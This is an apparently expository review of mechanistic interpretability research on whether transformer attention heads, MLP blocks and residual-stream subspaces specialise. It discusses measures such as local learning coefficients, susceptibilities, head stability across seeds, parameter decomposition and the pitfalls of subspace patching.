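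Ablation would give different results for each arrangement. Removing head 1 in the first row destroys the update for A and leaves B untouched, which looks like perfect specialisation. Removing it in the third row damages both updates, although the two factors remain in orthogonal subspaces. A researcher who looked only at attention patterns might describe head 1 in the third row as attending to the latest token and miss that it helps with two separate computations.

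The number of heads limits the choice. A single head has one attention pattern, so it couldn't supply both A's uneven weights and B's even ones. Attention weights are never negative, so a factor that needs a positive weight on one token and a negative weight on another requires at least two heads with opposite gains.

According to *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, the arrangement a model learns depends on the number of heads, how training proceeds, and the spectrum of the generator (the eigenvalues that govern how the influence of past tokens changes over time). An earlier LessWrong post, *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, showed two heads solving one task together, with outputs that make sense only in combination. Real language models show hints of such sharing too. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits one model's query and key matrices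 into pieces and finds that most pieces extend across every head in the layer.

In models trained on factored processes, the subspaces are separate but the heads may still be shared. This weakens the argument, made after the OPT experiment, that different subspaces for different topics imply different heads. Failing to find specialised heads also doesn't show that the stream has no separate subspaces.

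### Measuring how precisely code constrains a head

Natural text has no known list of factors, but a very small language model at least makes it practical to test every head on many types of text. Researchers at the research group Timaeus and the University of Melbourne did this with a 3-million-parameter model trained on text from the Pile. The model had two layers of eight heads and no MLP blocks.

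Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, measured how precisely training had to set each head's weights. Imagine all the small changes to a head's weights that raise the loss by less than some tolerance $t$. Together they fill a volume $\mathrm{vol}(t)$. The local learning coefficient is

$$\lambda = -\lim_{t \to 0} \log_2 \frac{\mathrm{vol}(t/2)}{\mathrm{vol}(t)}$$

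If halving the tolerance shrinks the volume to an eighth, the coefficient is 3. Weights that can change freely without affecting the loss add nothing to the coefficient. The volume is far too hard to compute, so the researchers make many small random changes to the weights, favouring changes that keep the loss low, and calculate the coefficient from the average rise in loss.

The "refined" version restricts the changes to one head, and can also measure the loss on a chosen type of text. If a head has a high coefficient on code, its weights must be set precisely for the model to predict code well.

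When the coefficients were measured on general text over the course of training, heads of the same type had similar curves, and an automatic clustering method recovered the types from the curves alone. Two heads in the second layer, 1:6 and 1:7, were induction heads. Most of the others were what the paper calls multigram heads, which memorise common sequences of three or four tokens. Multigram heads had higher coefficients than induction heads, as one would expect if memorising many sequences takes more information than following one simple rule.

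Wang, Hoogland and colleagues then switched to code. They predicted that the multigram heads' coefficients would fall, because many memorised phrases are rare in code, and that the induction heads' coefficients would rise, because code repeats variable names and syntax. Both predictions were correct. The two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on general text, but head 1:6 had a clearly higher one on code.

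To check what this difference meant, the researchers removed each induction head and looked at the tokens where the loss rose most. The examples for 1:6 had more punctuation and special characters, and the paper concludes that the head seems partly specialised to code. The evidence would also fit a narrower description, that 1:6 continues repeated patterns of punctuation, which are common in code but also occur in legal citations and tables. Likewise, heads 0:7 and 1:5 help match closing brackets, which code uses heavily but other text uses too.

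The estimates are also uncertain because the method assumes that the loss is at a local minimum, which is hard to verify and unlikely to hold during training. The researchers trust the ranking of the heads more than the exact values.

### Susceptibilities and the influence of the space character

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, studied the same small model with a measure borrowed from physics, where susceptibility describes how strongly a material responds to a magnetic field. Here the "field" is a slight change in the mix of training text, such as a little more code, and the response is a change in how the loss depends on one head's weights. For head $C$ the susceptibility is

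$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_C, \Delta L)$$

where $\phi_C$ is the rise in general loss when only that head's weights vary, and $\Delta L$ is the loss on the altered mix minus the general loss.

The sign of a susceptibility is easier to understand for a single token. If the random changes to a head that harm the model overall also make a token less likely, the head was probably helping to predict that token, and the susceptibility for that token, relative to the head's average, is negative. If the harmful changes make the token more likely, the head was probably suppressing it, and the susceptibility is positive.

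In a principal component analysis of tokens from all the datasets, the first component explained 95% of the variance among the first layer's heads and 99% among the second layer's. This component was nearly the same for every head and mainly distinguished the ends of words from their beginnings. The second component explained only 1.8% and 0.4% of the variance in the two layers, but it separated the heads involved in induction from the rest. A third component was loosely related to matching brackets.

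These components describe tasks that every kind of text requires, such as splitting text into words and repeating earlier sequences. Baker and colleagues also ran the analysis on whole text types, using measurements from throughout training. The shared component was smaller in that analysis but still explained 86% of the variance.

Some heads did stand out on particular text types. On GitHub code, head 0:1, which attends mainly to the previous token, had a susceptibility of about −0.05, while that of head 0:0 was slightly above zero. Head 0:1 was not an outlier on court opinions or Hacker News discussions. Much of the difference came from a single token, the space. In samples of 163,000 tokens, the space appeared about 43,000 times in code, 32,000 times in court opinions and 16,000 times on Hacker News.

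Head 0:1 had an average susceptibility of −1.89 on the space token, compared with −1.49 for head 0:0. Over 43,000 spaces, this difference accounts for about 17,000 of the total gap of 60,000 between the two heads' negative susceptibilities. So nearly a third of what looks like a response to code is a response to indentation and other spacing. The rest could come from something more specific to code, but the analysis doesn't identify it.

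Heads can also respond in opposite ways within one type of text. In research papers, head 0:0 had a positive susceptibility to "to" as an English word and a negative one to the same letters in a LaTeX arrow command. An average over all research papers would hide this difference. Here the head's response follows the notation more closely than the subject.

The size of the response depends on how far each text type is from the training mix, so a larger number for code than for law doesn't by itself mean that the head matters more for code. Text that closely resembles the training data produces small responses by definition, which may be why web pages hardly distinguished the heads.

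For individual tokens, a head's susceptibility had almost no correlation with the damage from removing that head. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that their measure adds new information. It also means that ablation can't confirm a head's speciality as measured by susceptibility, at least for single tokens. The model has no MLP blocks, so neither study allows a comparison between heads and MLPs.

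### Whether heads keep their roles in new training runs

Baker and colleagues trained the model three more times with different random starting weights. The second component again picked out the induction heads and their partners, but their locations and number varied between runs. The original run and one of the new ones had two induction heads. The other two runs had only one, so they couldn't have a division in which one induction head leans towards code and another towards ordinary prose.

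*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a much larger scale. The researchers used 26 versions of GPT-style models, with 2 to 12 layers and 7 million to 124 million parameters. They trained each smaller version 50 times and each 12-layer version 5 times, changing only the random seed.

A head's number means nothing across runs, so each head has to be matched with its closest counterpart. For head $i$ in run $m$, Bali and colleagues flattened its table of attention weights on a prompt into one long vector and compared it with every head in the same layer of another run. The stability score is

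$$S_i^{(m)} = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n \ne m} \max_j \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \cos\big(A_i^m(p),\, A_j^n(p)\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of runs, $P$ is the set of prompts and $A_i^m(p)$ is the flattened table. A score of 1 means that every other run has a head with identical attention.

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In an eight-layer model, the average score fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again in the later layers. Letting a head match one in any layer raised the scores only slightly. The dip was larger in deeper models, and scores fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens.

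The high scores in the early and late layers may partly reflect repetition, because heads there attended in much the same way as others in their own layer. Middle-layer heads were more distinct. If all eight heads in a layer mostly attend to the first token, each will have a close match in every run, even if no run has eight heads with different roles. Heads in the middle layers therefore look the most specialised, but their specialities are the least likely to recur across runs. In deeper layers, the unstable heads were more important to the model than the stable ones.

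Training with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser that keeps weights small, also made heads more stable. Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. So how the heads divide their work depends partly on training choices that may have little effect on how well the model predicts text.

The residual stream was comparatively stable from run to run. Separately trained models have no common coordinates, so this means that they represent text in similar ways once their different coordinates are accounted for, not that code always lies along the same directions. We would expect the residual stream to be more stable than the heads if training constrains the sum of the heads' outputs more tightly than each head's share, as it does in the factored processes. But the study compares attention patterns, and doesn't test whether the heads' outputs add up to the same total in different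 runs.

A label such as "code head" therefore describes one trained model and needs checking on other inputs as well as in other runs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examined how Pythia models copy repeated sequences, using inputs sorted into frequency bands. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads with the attention pattern typical of induction belonged to a core the bands shared. Someone who searched only one band for copying heads could have mistaken these for specialists in that band.

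### Giving attention and MLP blocks separate streams

Another approach builds the division into the architecture. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) splits the residual stream into two vectors per token. The token stream starts as the token's embedding, and in the default design only attention updates it. The context stream starts at zero, and only the MLP blocks update it. The design can also restrict how information mixes between heads.

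Keeping attention and MLP outputs in separate streams has consequences only when components treat the two streams differently. The ordinary residual stream is already a sum, so one can always split it into a token stream, which holds the embedding and the attention outputs, and a context stream, which holds the MLP outputs. If every component reads the sum of the two, the model behaves like a standard transformer, and *The Dual-Stream Transformer* uses this arrangement as its baseline. In the strictest version of the separation, the token stream keeps the original embedding through all the layers, so it always identifies the input token.

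Separate streams also don't ensure that attention and MLP outputs point in different directions. The two streams have the same width, and an MLP block can write to the context stream along the same direction that a head uses in the token stream. The design makes it easier to tell which kind of component wrote something, but that is different from components specialising to distinct subspaces of a single stream.

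### Giving each training goal its own streams

*Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* assigns streams to training goals but does not restrict which streams the components use. It starts from ModernBERT, a pretrained model that encodes text for tasks such as search, and gives it two or four parallel streams. The model then learns to match questions with documents in two ways, by shared words and by meaning. At the output, each method reads only its own half of the streams, while in a control model both methods read all of them.

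Each attention or MLP block $f$ reads one weighted sum of the streams and writes one output back to all of them, with a different strength for each:

$$u = \sum_s p_s\, x^{(s)}, \qquad x^{(s)}_{\text{new}} = \sum_{r} A_{sr}\, x^{(r)} + q_s\, f(u)$$

The read gates $p_s$ and write gates $q_s$ are learned, as is the matrix $A$ that mixes the streams.

The specialised model resembled the control until the last layers. With four streams, the two streams assigned to the same goal had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, compared with about 0.26 for streams assigned to different goals. In the control, all the streams stayed very similar to one another.

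The MLP blocks came to read mainly from the word-matching streams and write mainly to the other goal's streams. In the final layer, the share of their reading that came from the word-matching streams rose by about 30 percentage points, and the share of their writing that went there fell by about 25. Both shares had started near 50%.

Specialisation improved search results modestly. With four streams in the smaller model, the average score on 13 datasets was 0.453, compared with 0.441 in the control, and nine of the datasets improved. The gain was the same size when the researchers retrained both models with no mixing between streams, so the improvement must come from the read and write gates.

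Without mixing, the final content of stream $s$ is simply

$$x^{(s)} = x_0 + \sum_l q_{l,s}\, v_l$$

where $x_0$ is the starting vector and $v_l$ is the output of block $l$. Every stream receives the same outputs in different proportions. A block can't send one fact to the word-matching streams and another to the meaning-matching ones, so the streams can differ only in how much of each block's output they contain.

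The low cosine similarity may also exaggerate how different the streams are. The researchers averaged each stream over all tokens before comparing the streams, which preserves any constant offset and removes much of what distinguishes one token from another. They also measured centred kernel alignment, which ignores offsets and rotations, and it stayed close to 1 throughout the network. The streams may therefore have held much the same information about the tokens in shifted or rotated form. The gradients give better evidence of specialisation, because in the upper layers each goal's training signal became concentrated in its own streams.

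The control is more informative about ordinary language models than the specialised version is. It had the same separate streams and gates, and the same two goals to learn, but its streams hardly diverged and its MLP gates hardly shifted. Providing separate streams and gates was not enough to make the model use them differently. This was a weak test, though, because the streams began as identical copies within a pretrained model and fine-tuning made only one pass through about 90,000 question-and-passage pairs. A model trained from scratch with several streams might separate them more.

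## Directions inside heads and subspaces that cross them

Heads and blocks may both be units of the wrong size. When Pochinkov and Schoots pruned three small models, deleting individual attention neurons separated code from general text much better than deleting whole heads did, so one head may have several functions. In models trained on factored processes, several heads can also contribute to the same function. Researchers have therefore tried units smaller than a head and units that span several heads.

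### Singular directions as units

Merullo and colleagues used the singular value decomposition to find low-rank channels between heads. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) used it to look for separate functions inside each head and MLP block of GPT-2 small. They appended a constant 1 to every input vector so that each matrix could include its biases. A head then has a query-key matrix with 64 singular directions and an output-value matrix with 65. An MLP block has an input matrix and an output matrix, each with about 768 singular directions.

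To find out which directions a task needs, they give each direction a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1. In the output-value and MLP matrices, the masked component computes

$$\sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}\big(m_k\, x + (1-m_k)\, x_{\text{corrupt}}\big)$$

where $x$ is the normal input and $x_{\text{corrupt}}$ is the input at the same place when the model reads a slightly different prompt with a different answer. A direction with a mask of 1 works normally. A direction with a mask of 0 still has a realistic value, but one that belongs to the wrong prompt. In the query-key matrices the mask only scales the direction down, because mixing two prompts there would give one head two incompatible sets of attention scores.

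The model's weights stay fixed while training adjusts the masks to minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, p_m) + \lambda \sum_k m_k$$

The first term, the KL divergence, is zero when the masked model's predictions $p_m$ match the original predictions $p$. The second term pushes masks towards zero.

The researchers trained masks for the name task, for a "greater-than" task in which the model must complete a year so that it is later than one given in the prompt, and for a task of choosing "he" or "she" to match a name.

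| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Same prediction as the full model | Accuracy (masked, full) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 91.3% | 0.21 | 77% | 70%, 79% |
| Greater-than | 95.2% | 0.23 | 33% | not given |
| Pronouns | 96.8% | 0.13 | 86% | 75%, 77% |

Ahmad and colleagues write that removing over 95% of the directions had minimal impact on the last two tasks. This fairly describes the pronoun results, but on greater-than the masked model's top answer matched the full model's only a third of the time. Many years are correct answers in that task, so a small shift in probabilities can change the top one. GPT-2 small has about 37,000 directions by this count, so removing 91.3% of them for the name task still leaves around 3,200.

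The trained masks matched the model's predictions better than keeping the directions with the largest gains or a random selection.

The most detailed example is name mover head 9.6, in which Ahmad and colleagues describe three functions. The direction with the largest gain responds 20 to 25 times as strongly to the first token of the text as to later tokens. The seventh direction separates names (average activation 3.5) from action words such as "went" and "gave" (average −4.4). The twenty-eighth also picks out names, often responding more strongly to a first mention than to a second (5.2 and 2.1 for "Kevin" in one prompt).

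These functions may be less separate than they appear. The decomposition always produces orthogonal directions, so orthogonality is not evidence that their functions are independent. Two of the three directions also respond strongly to names. Directions similar to the first-token direction appear in other heads and layers regardless of the task, so it may be related more to attention sinks than to copying names. Ahmad and colleagues inferred all three roles from the tokens that activate each direction, and acknowledge that they have not fully established each direction's causal effect.

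In a causal test on the pronoun task, rescaling directions that consistently raise the score of "he" or "she" flipped the model's choice every time. But pushing the residual stream along a direction that favours "he" would make "he" more likely even if the model normally relied on something else to choose the pronoun.

### Dividing the stream without labels

Singular directions are computed from one matrix at a time, so they divide a single component rather than the residual stream that all components share. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) divides the stream, using only recorded activations.

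Huang and Hahn start from the idea that many features exclude one another. If the previous token is "the", it can't also be "a". Features that never occur together can share a few dimensions at non-right angles because they rarely interfere, while features that do occur together need orthogonal directions. In a toy network with 40 features and 12 dimensions, they split the features into two groups of 20 and allowed at most one feature per group to be active. Training placed the groups in orthogonal subspaces and packed the features of each group together.

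To recover such subspaces in a real model, they learn an orthogonal matrix $R$ that rotates the stream, and cut the rotated coordinates into blocks. If $\hat h_n^{(s)}$ is the part of activation $n$ that falls in block $s$, training minimises the average distance to the nearest other activation within each block:

$$\min_{R}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\sum_{n}\; \min_{m\neq n}\; \mathrm{dist}\big(\hat h_n^{(s)},\, \hat h_m^{(s)}\big), \qquad \hat h_n = R\,h_n$$

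A small example shows why this works. Suppose 100 tokens cover every combination of two variables with ten values each, and a model stores the variables along perpendicular axes. Along either axis, every token has the same coordinate as nine others, so its nearest neighbour is at distance zero. Rotating the axes by an arbitrary angle generally gives the tokens 100 different coordinates along each new axis, so the distance to the nearest neighbour is no longer zero.

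Huang and Hahn also have to determine the number and size of the blocks from the data. They begin with small blocks of equal size, at least 32 dimensions each, and measure how much the activation in one block reveals about the activation in another. They merge any two blocks that share too much information, then continue training.

They tested the result on GPT-2 small, using the known circuits for the name and greater-than tasks. In each of five tests, they replaced one block's activation with its value from a prompt that differed in a single respect, such as the previous token, the position of the repeated name or the last two digits of a year. If one block holds that piece of information, replacing that block's activation should produce nearly all of the effect. The Gini coefficient measures this concentration, from 0 when all blocks have equal effects to close to 1 when one block has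 nearly all of the effect.

The learned blocks averaged 0.71, compared with 0.21 to 0.38 for four alternatives, including random rotations and principal components. Huang and Hahn consider anything above 0.6 satisfactory. The repeated name itself was the least concentrated, at 0.50 before adjusting for the size of the blocks. Huang and Hahn also used these tests to choose their method's settings, so the average is probably somewhat inflated.

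They then looked for texts with similar activations in each block. In the stream after layer 4, one block encoded the current token, another the previous token, a third the position in the text and a fourth the topic. In the topic block, for instance, a token in a passage about licences and permission had an activation similar to those from other passages on that subject.

The topic block bears on whether code, law and news have their own subspaces. Huang and Hahn's reasoning implies they shouldn't, because a passage is usually only one of these, and mutually exclusive features can share a subspace. "Code" and "court opinion" would then be different values in one topic subspace, much as "the" and "a" are different values in the previous-token subspace. The study doesn't test this with labelled categories, and some blocks had no clear interpretation.

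For larger models, Huang and Hahn used prompts that contradict what the model has learned. In one, a false statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature is followed by a true sentence about another laureate and then a question about Planck's field. The model can copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics". To disrupt recall, they took activations from a version that replaces Planck's name at both mentions with an invented one, which the model has learned nothing about. To disrupt copying, they used a version with the invented name only at the first mention, so that the final question no longer matches the false statement.

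Qwen2.5-1.5B normally copied the false answer about 60% of the time. Patching one 256-dimensional block at layer 11 to disrupt recall raised that rate to 100%, the same as patching all 1,536 dimensions. Patching the same block to disrupt copying left the rate of recalled answers unchanged. A separate 64-dimensional block affected copying but not recall. Gemma-2-2B also had blocks that mainly affected either recall or copying, whereas the alternative ways of dividing the stream typically produced blocks that affected both.

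This is good evidence that one layer's stream can keep two sources of an answer apart, but it doesn't identify which components write to each block. Huang and Hahn propose tracing this through the weights, and expect that several heads may serve one connection between blocks and that one head may serve several. The blocks are orthogonal by design, so the method can't show whether the model's own subspaces overlap. Their minimum size of 32 dimensions would also hide a variable that needs only one or two.

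### Splitting weights into subcomponents

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes a way to divide a model's weights into pieces that can span several attention heads. The researchers trained a 67-million-parameter model on part of the Pile. The model has four layers, a 768-dimensional residual stream and six 128-dimensional heads per layer.

They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

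$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each subcomponent measures its input along one direction $v_c$ and writes along one direction $u_c$. A singular value decomposition has the same form, but the directions of subcomponents needn't be orthogonal and there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has dimensions, so they can represent computations in superposition. In the query matrix of a whole attention block, $u_c$ has entries for all six heads, so one subcomponent can change the queries of every head in the layer.

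A second network learns to predict how important each subcomponent is for each token, as a number $g$ from 0 to 1. During training, the researchers multiply each subcomponent by a mask between $g$ and 1 and require the model's predictions to stay nearly the same. A subcomponent with $g = 0$ must therefore be safe to keep, weaken or remove. They draw some masks at random and search for others that change the predictions as much as possible. Further terms in the loss encourage the explanation to use few subcomponents per token and each subcomponent to matter on few tokens.

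The damaging masks expose subcomponents that cancel each other. Suppose one subcomponent raises a logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a method that only removed all the "unimportant" subcomponents together could classify both as unimportant. Removing either one alone shifts the logit by 3, so the method that uses damaging masks has to classify both as important.

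The full decomposition had room for 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use and an average of 205 were needed per token. Keeping only those with importance above zero raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition held up only against a limited search for damaging masks. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents still affect the output a great deal. The paper argues that complete resistance to such masks wouldn't be desirable.

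### One query subcomponent, several heads

Attention to the previous token is the clearest case of a function spread across heads. In layer 1, counting from zero, head 1 gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and several other heads in the layer give it a substantial share. The researchers traced this behaviour to query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329. Together, in head 1 and in other heads, they raise the attention scores of recent tokens and have a weak or negative effect on those of distant ones.

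Removing query subcomponent 316 strongly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that otherwise attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect on the average attention pattern. Ablating head 1 alone would have missed the other heads' contribution.

Subcomponent 316 does more than direct attention to the previous token. It matters on 97% of tokens, and it also combines with key subcomponent 119 to direct attention to earlier punctuation, line breaks and brackets. In a more specific test, subtracting only the interaction between 316 and 329 from the attention scores also destroyed attention to recent tokens in the heads that had it. This supports treating the pair as the previous-token unit.

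Query subcomponent 308, which responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" and helps detect phrases like "it is" and "there are", was less widely distributed. Most of its weight was in head 3, with a smaller share in head 5 and very little elsewhere. Attributing this function to head 3 would be rough but usable.

Several heads that attend to the same previous token could copy the same information from it or different information. The researchers compared the heads' read and write subspaces, giving more weight to directions along which the activations vary. The read subspaces overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly less, and the write subspaces about as much or slightly more. Head 1 read from directions noticeably different from those of some other heads, but its overlap with heads 0 and 2 was close to random.

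A heading in the paper describes these subspaces as non-overlapping, but the text reports only weak evidence that the heads use distinct ones, and even that depends on what "distinct" means. As in GPT-2 small, the heads of one layer have just enough dimensions to use completely separate subspaces. Overlap near the random level therefore suggests that the heads don't simply duplicate one another, but not that training has given each its own subspace. For attention to punctuation, the heads again read from fairly different subspaces but wrote to somewhat more similar ones than expected by chance.

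### Attention superposition

Researchers often use "attention superposition" to mean that a function is distributed over several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* recommends reserving the term for attention blocks that spread functions over a smaller number of heads than there are functions. Under this definition, six heads that jointly perform two functions are not an example of superposition. The narrower definition is closer to that of superposition in the residual stream, where features outnumber dimensions.

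Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a toy model of the narrower case. The researchers generated five "attentional features", each with its own attention pattern $A_f$ and its own output-value matrix $W_f$. A model then had to reproduce their combined effect with only two heads. It learned a pair of mixing weights for each feature, written here as a two-dimensional vector $m_f$, and used them to combine both the patterns and the matrices. Multiplying out the two heads gives

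$$\sum_{f}\sum_{g} (m_f \cdot m_g)\; A_f W_g$$

before a final ReLU. The terms with $f = g$ are the five wanted functions. The others are interference, in which the model moves one feature's information according to another feature's attention pattern. Five vectors in a plane can't all be orthogonal. If they had length 1 and pointed in evenly spaced directions, for example, their dot products would be 0.31 or −0.81, so the interference could be large.

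Unwanted terms can be tolerable when most entries in the patterns and matrices are zero, because they then rarely coincide with anything that affects the output. The geometry of the learned mixing weights closely resembled what Elhage and colleagues had found for features in their toy models of superposition. Anthropic's researchers tended to see no superposition when the output-value matrices were dense. They presented the work as preliminary. The toy model also avoids a difficulty that real heads face, because it received ready-made attention patterns to mix, whereas a real head has to compute its pattern from queries and keys.

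### How a patched subspace can mislead

Searching for units freely makes it easier to find a unit that the model doesn't actually use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this happens when a researcher patches a single direction. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, patching prompt A's value into prompt B changes B's activation to

$$h_B' = h_B + \big(v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B\big)\,v$$

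Patching along $v$ can change the answer only if the activation's component along $v$ differs between the prompts and movement along $v$ affects the output. Two unrelated directions can each supply one of these properties. The component along the first, "disconnected" direction differs between the prompts but has no effect on anything later, while the component along the second, "dormant" direction could affect the output but is the same in both prompts. Patching along the sum of the two directions uses the difference in the disconnected direction to activate the dormant one.

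Their smallest example has one input $x$, three hidden units with values $(x, 0, x)$, and an output equal to twice the second unit plus the third. The output is therefore $x$, and all of it comes through the third unit. An input of 1 gives hidden values (1, 0, 1). Patching in an input of 3 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes them to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 3, as it would for an input of 3, even though the patch leaves the third unit unchanged.

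In GPT-2 small, each MLP block's output matrix maps 3,072 neuron activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues applied distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it produces the desired answer, to the layer 8 MLP block in the name task. Patching the learned direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the stream, patching reduced the preference by 13.5%. Patching the entire MLP activation increased it by 8%.

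When they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, which can't contain anything the model had learned about names, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. The same problem occurred with 100-dimensional subspaces. In GPT-2 XL, they found similar directions that made the model give a false location for a landmark, in layers where patching the whole MLP activation barely affected the choice between the true and false locations.

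### Checks on a learned subspace

The same study includes a direction that passed the tests. It lies in the residual stream after layer 8, between the inhibition heads that write the position of the repeated name and the name movers that read it. Patching this direction reduced the preference for the correct name by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average. Patching only the part that the name movers' query matrices can read still reduced the preference by 127.5%. The inhibition heads wrote along the direction, and it had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction that the name movers' attention was most sensitive to.

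These results suggest deleting any part of the direction that later components can't read, patching the whole activation for comparison, and identifying what normally writes to and reads from the direction. Makelov and colleagues also tested their directions on names and sentence templates not used in training, because DAS could overfit when the training data had few names. Everything written earlier at a token has to pass through the residual stream, so it is a safer place to intervene than an MLP's hidden layer.

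Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute that the failed cases are illusions. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they argue that the definition would also reject intuitive, desirable explanations, and that the cases observed in practice result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Illusory and genuine directions are hard to distinguish in the toy network because, as Makelov and colleagues point out, rotating its hidden units makes the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal. They reply that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream, which are different parts of the model.

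Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a check that doesn't require deciding which pathways are dormant. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between two prompts' activations at some point in the model, and $w$ the gradient of the answer's score there. To a first approximation, patching along direction $d$ changes the score by $(w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)$. Adding this up over a full set of orthogonal directions gives

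$$\sum_k (w\cdot d_k)(d_k\cdot\Delta) = w\cdot\Delta$$

which is the effect of patching the whole activation. If $w = (2, -1)$ and $\Delta = (1, 1)$, the whole patch changes the score by 1, while patching the first coordinate alone changes it by 2. The part exceeds the whole only because the other coordinate pushes the other way, and this needn't mean that the first coordinate isolates a concept more cleanly.

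Training can select for this excess. In a sentiment task on six small models, DAS directions learned just before the output had 2.0 to 4.8 times the effect of changing the entire input. Tanyel and Ayvaz then trained DAS to match the effect of changing the entire input instead of making the new answer as likely as possible. Across fourteen models, this brought the effects of directions learned just before the output close to that target. Even the direction that passed Makelov and colleagues' tests shows some excess, scoring 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole residual stream.

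The three ways of finding smaller or cross-head units differ in how exposed they are to this problem. Ahmad and colleagues train their masks to reproduce the model's own predictions, which doesn't reward an exaggerated effect. They also use only singular directions with nonzero gain, which excludes the disconnected part of an MLP's hidden layer. Huang and Hahn learn their blocks without using the model's output, and the recall block in Qwen had the same effect as the whole stream. However, they measured the share of copied answers, which can't exceed 100%, so a larger effect might not have shown up.

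Parameter decomposition handles the problem differently. A dormant pathway can also be described as two subspaces whose effects normally cancel, and because the method searches for damaging masks, it treats cancelling subcomponents as important. But this protection depends on how well the search finds such masks, and 160 steps were enough to find combinations that the published decomposition doesn't withstand.
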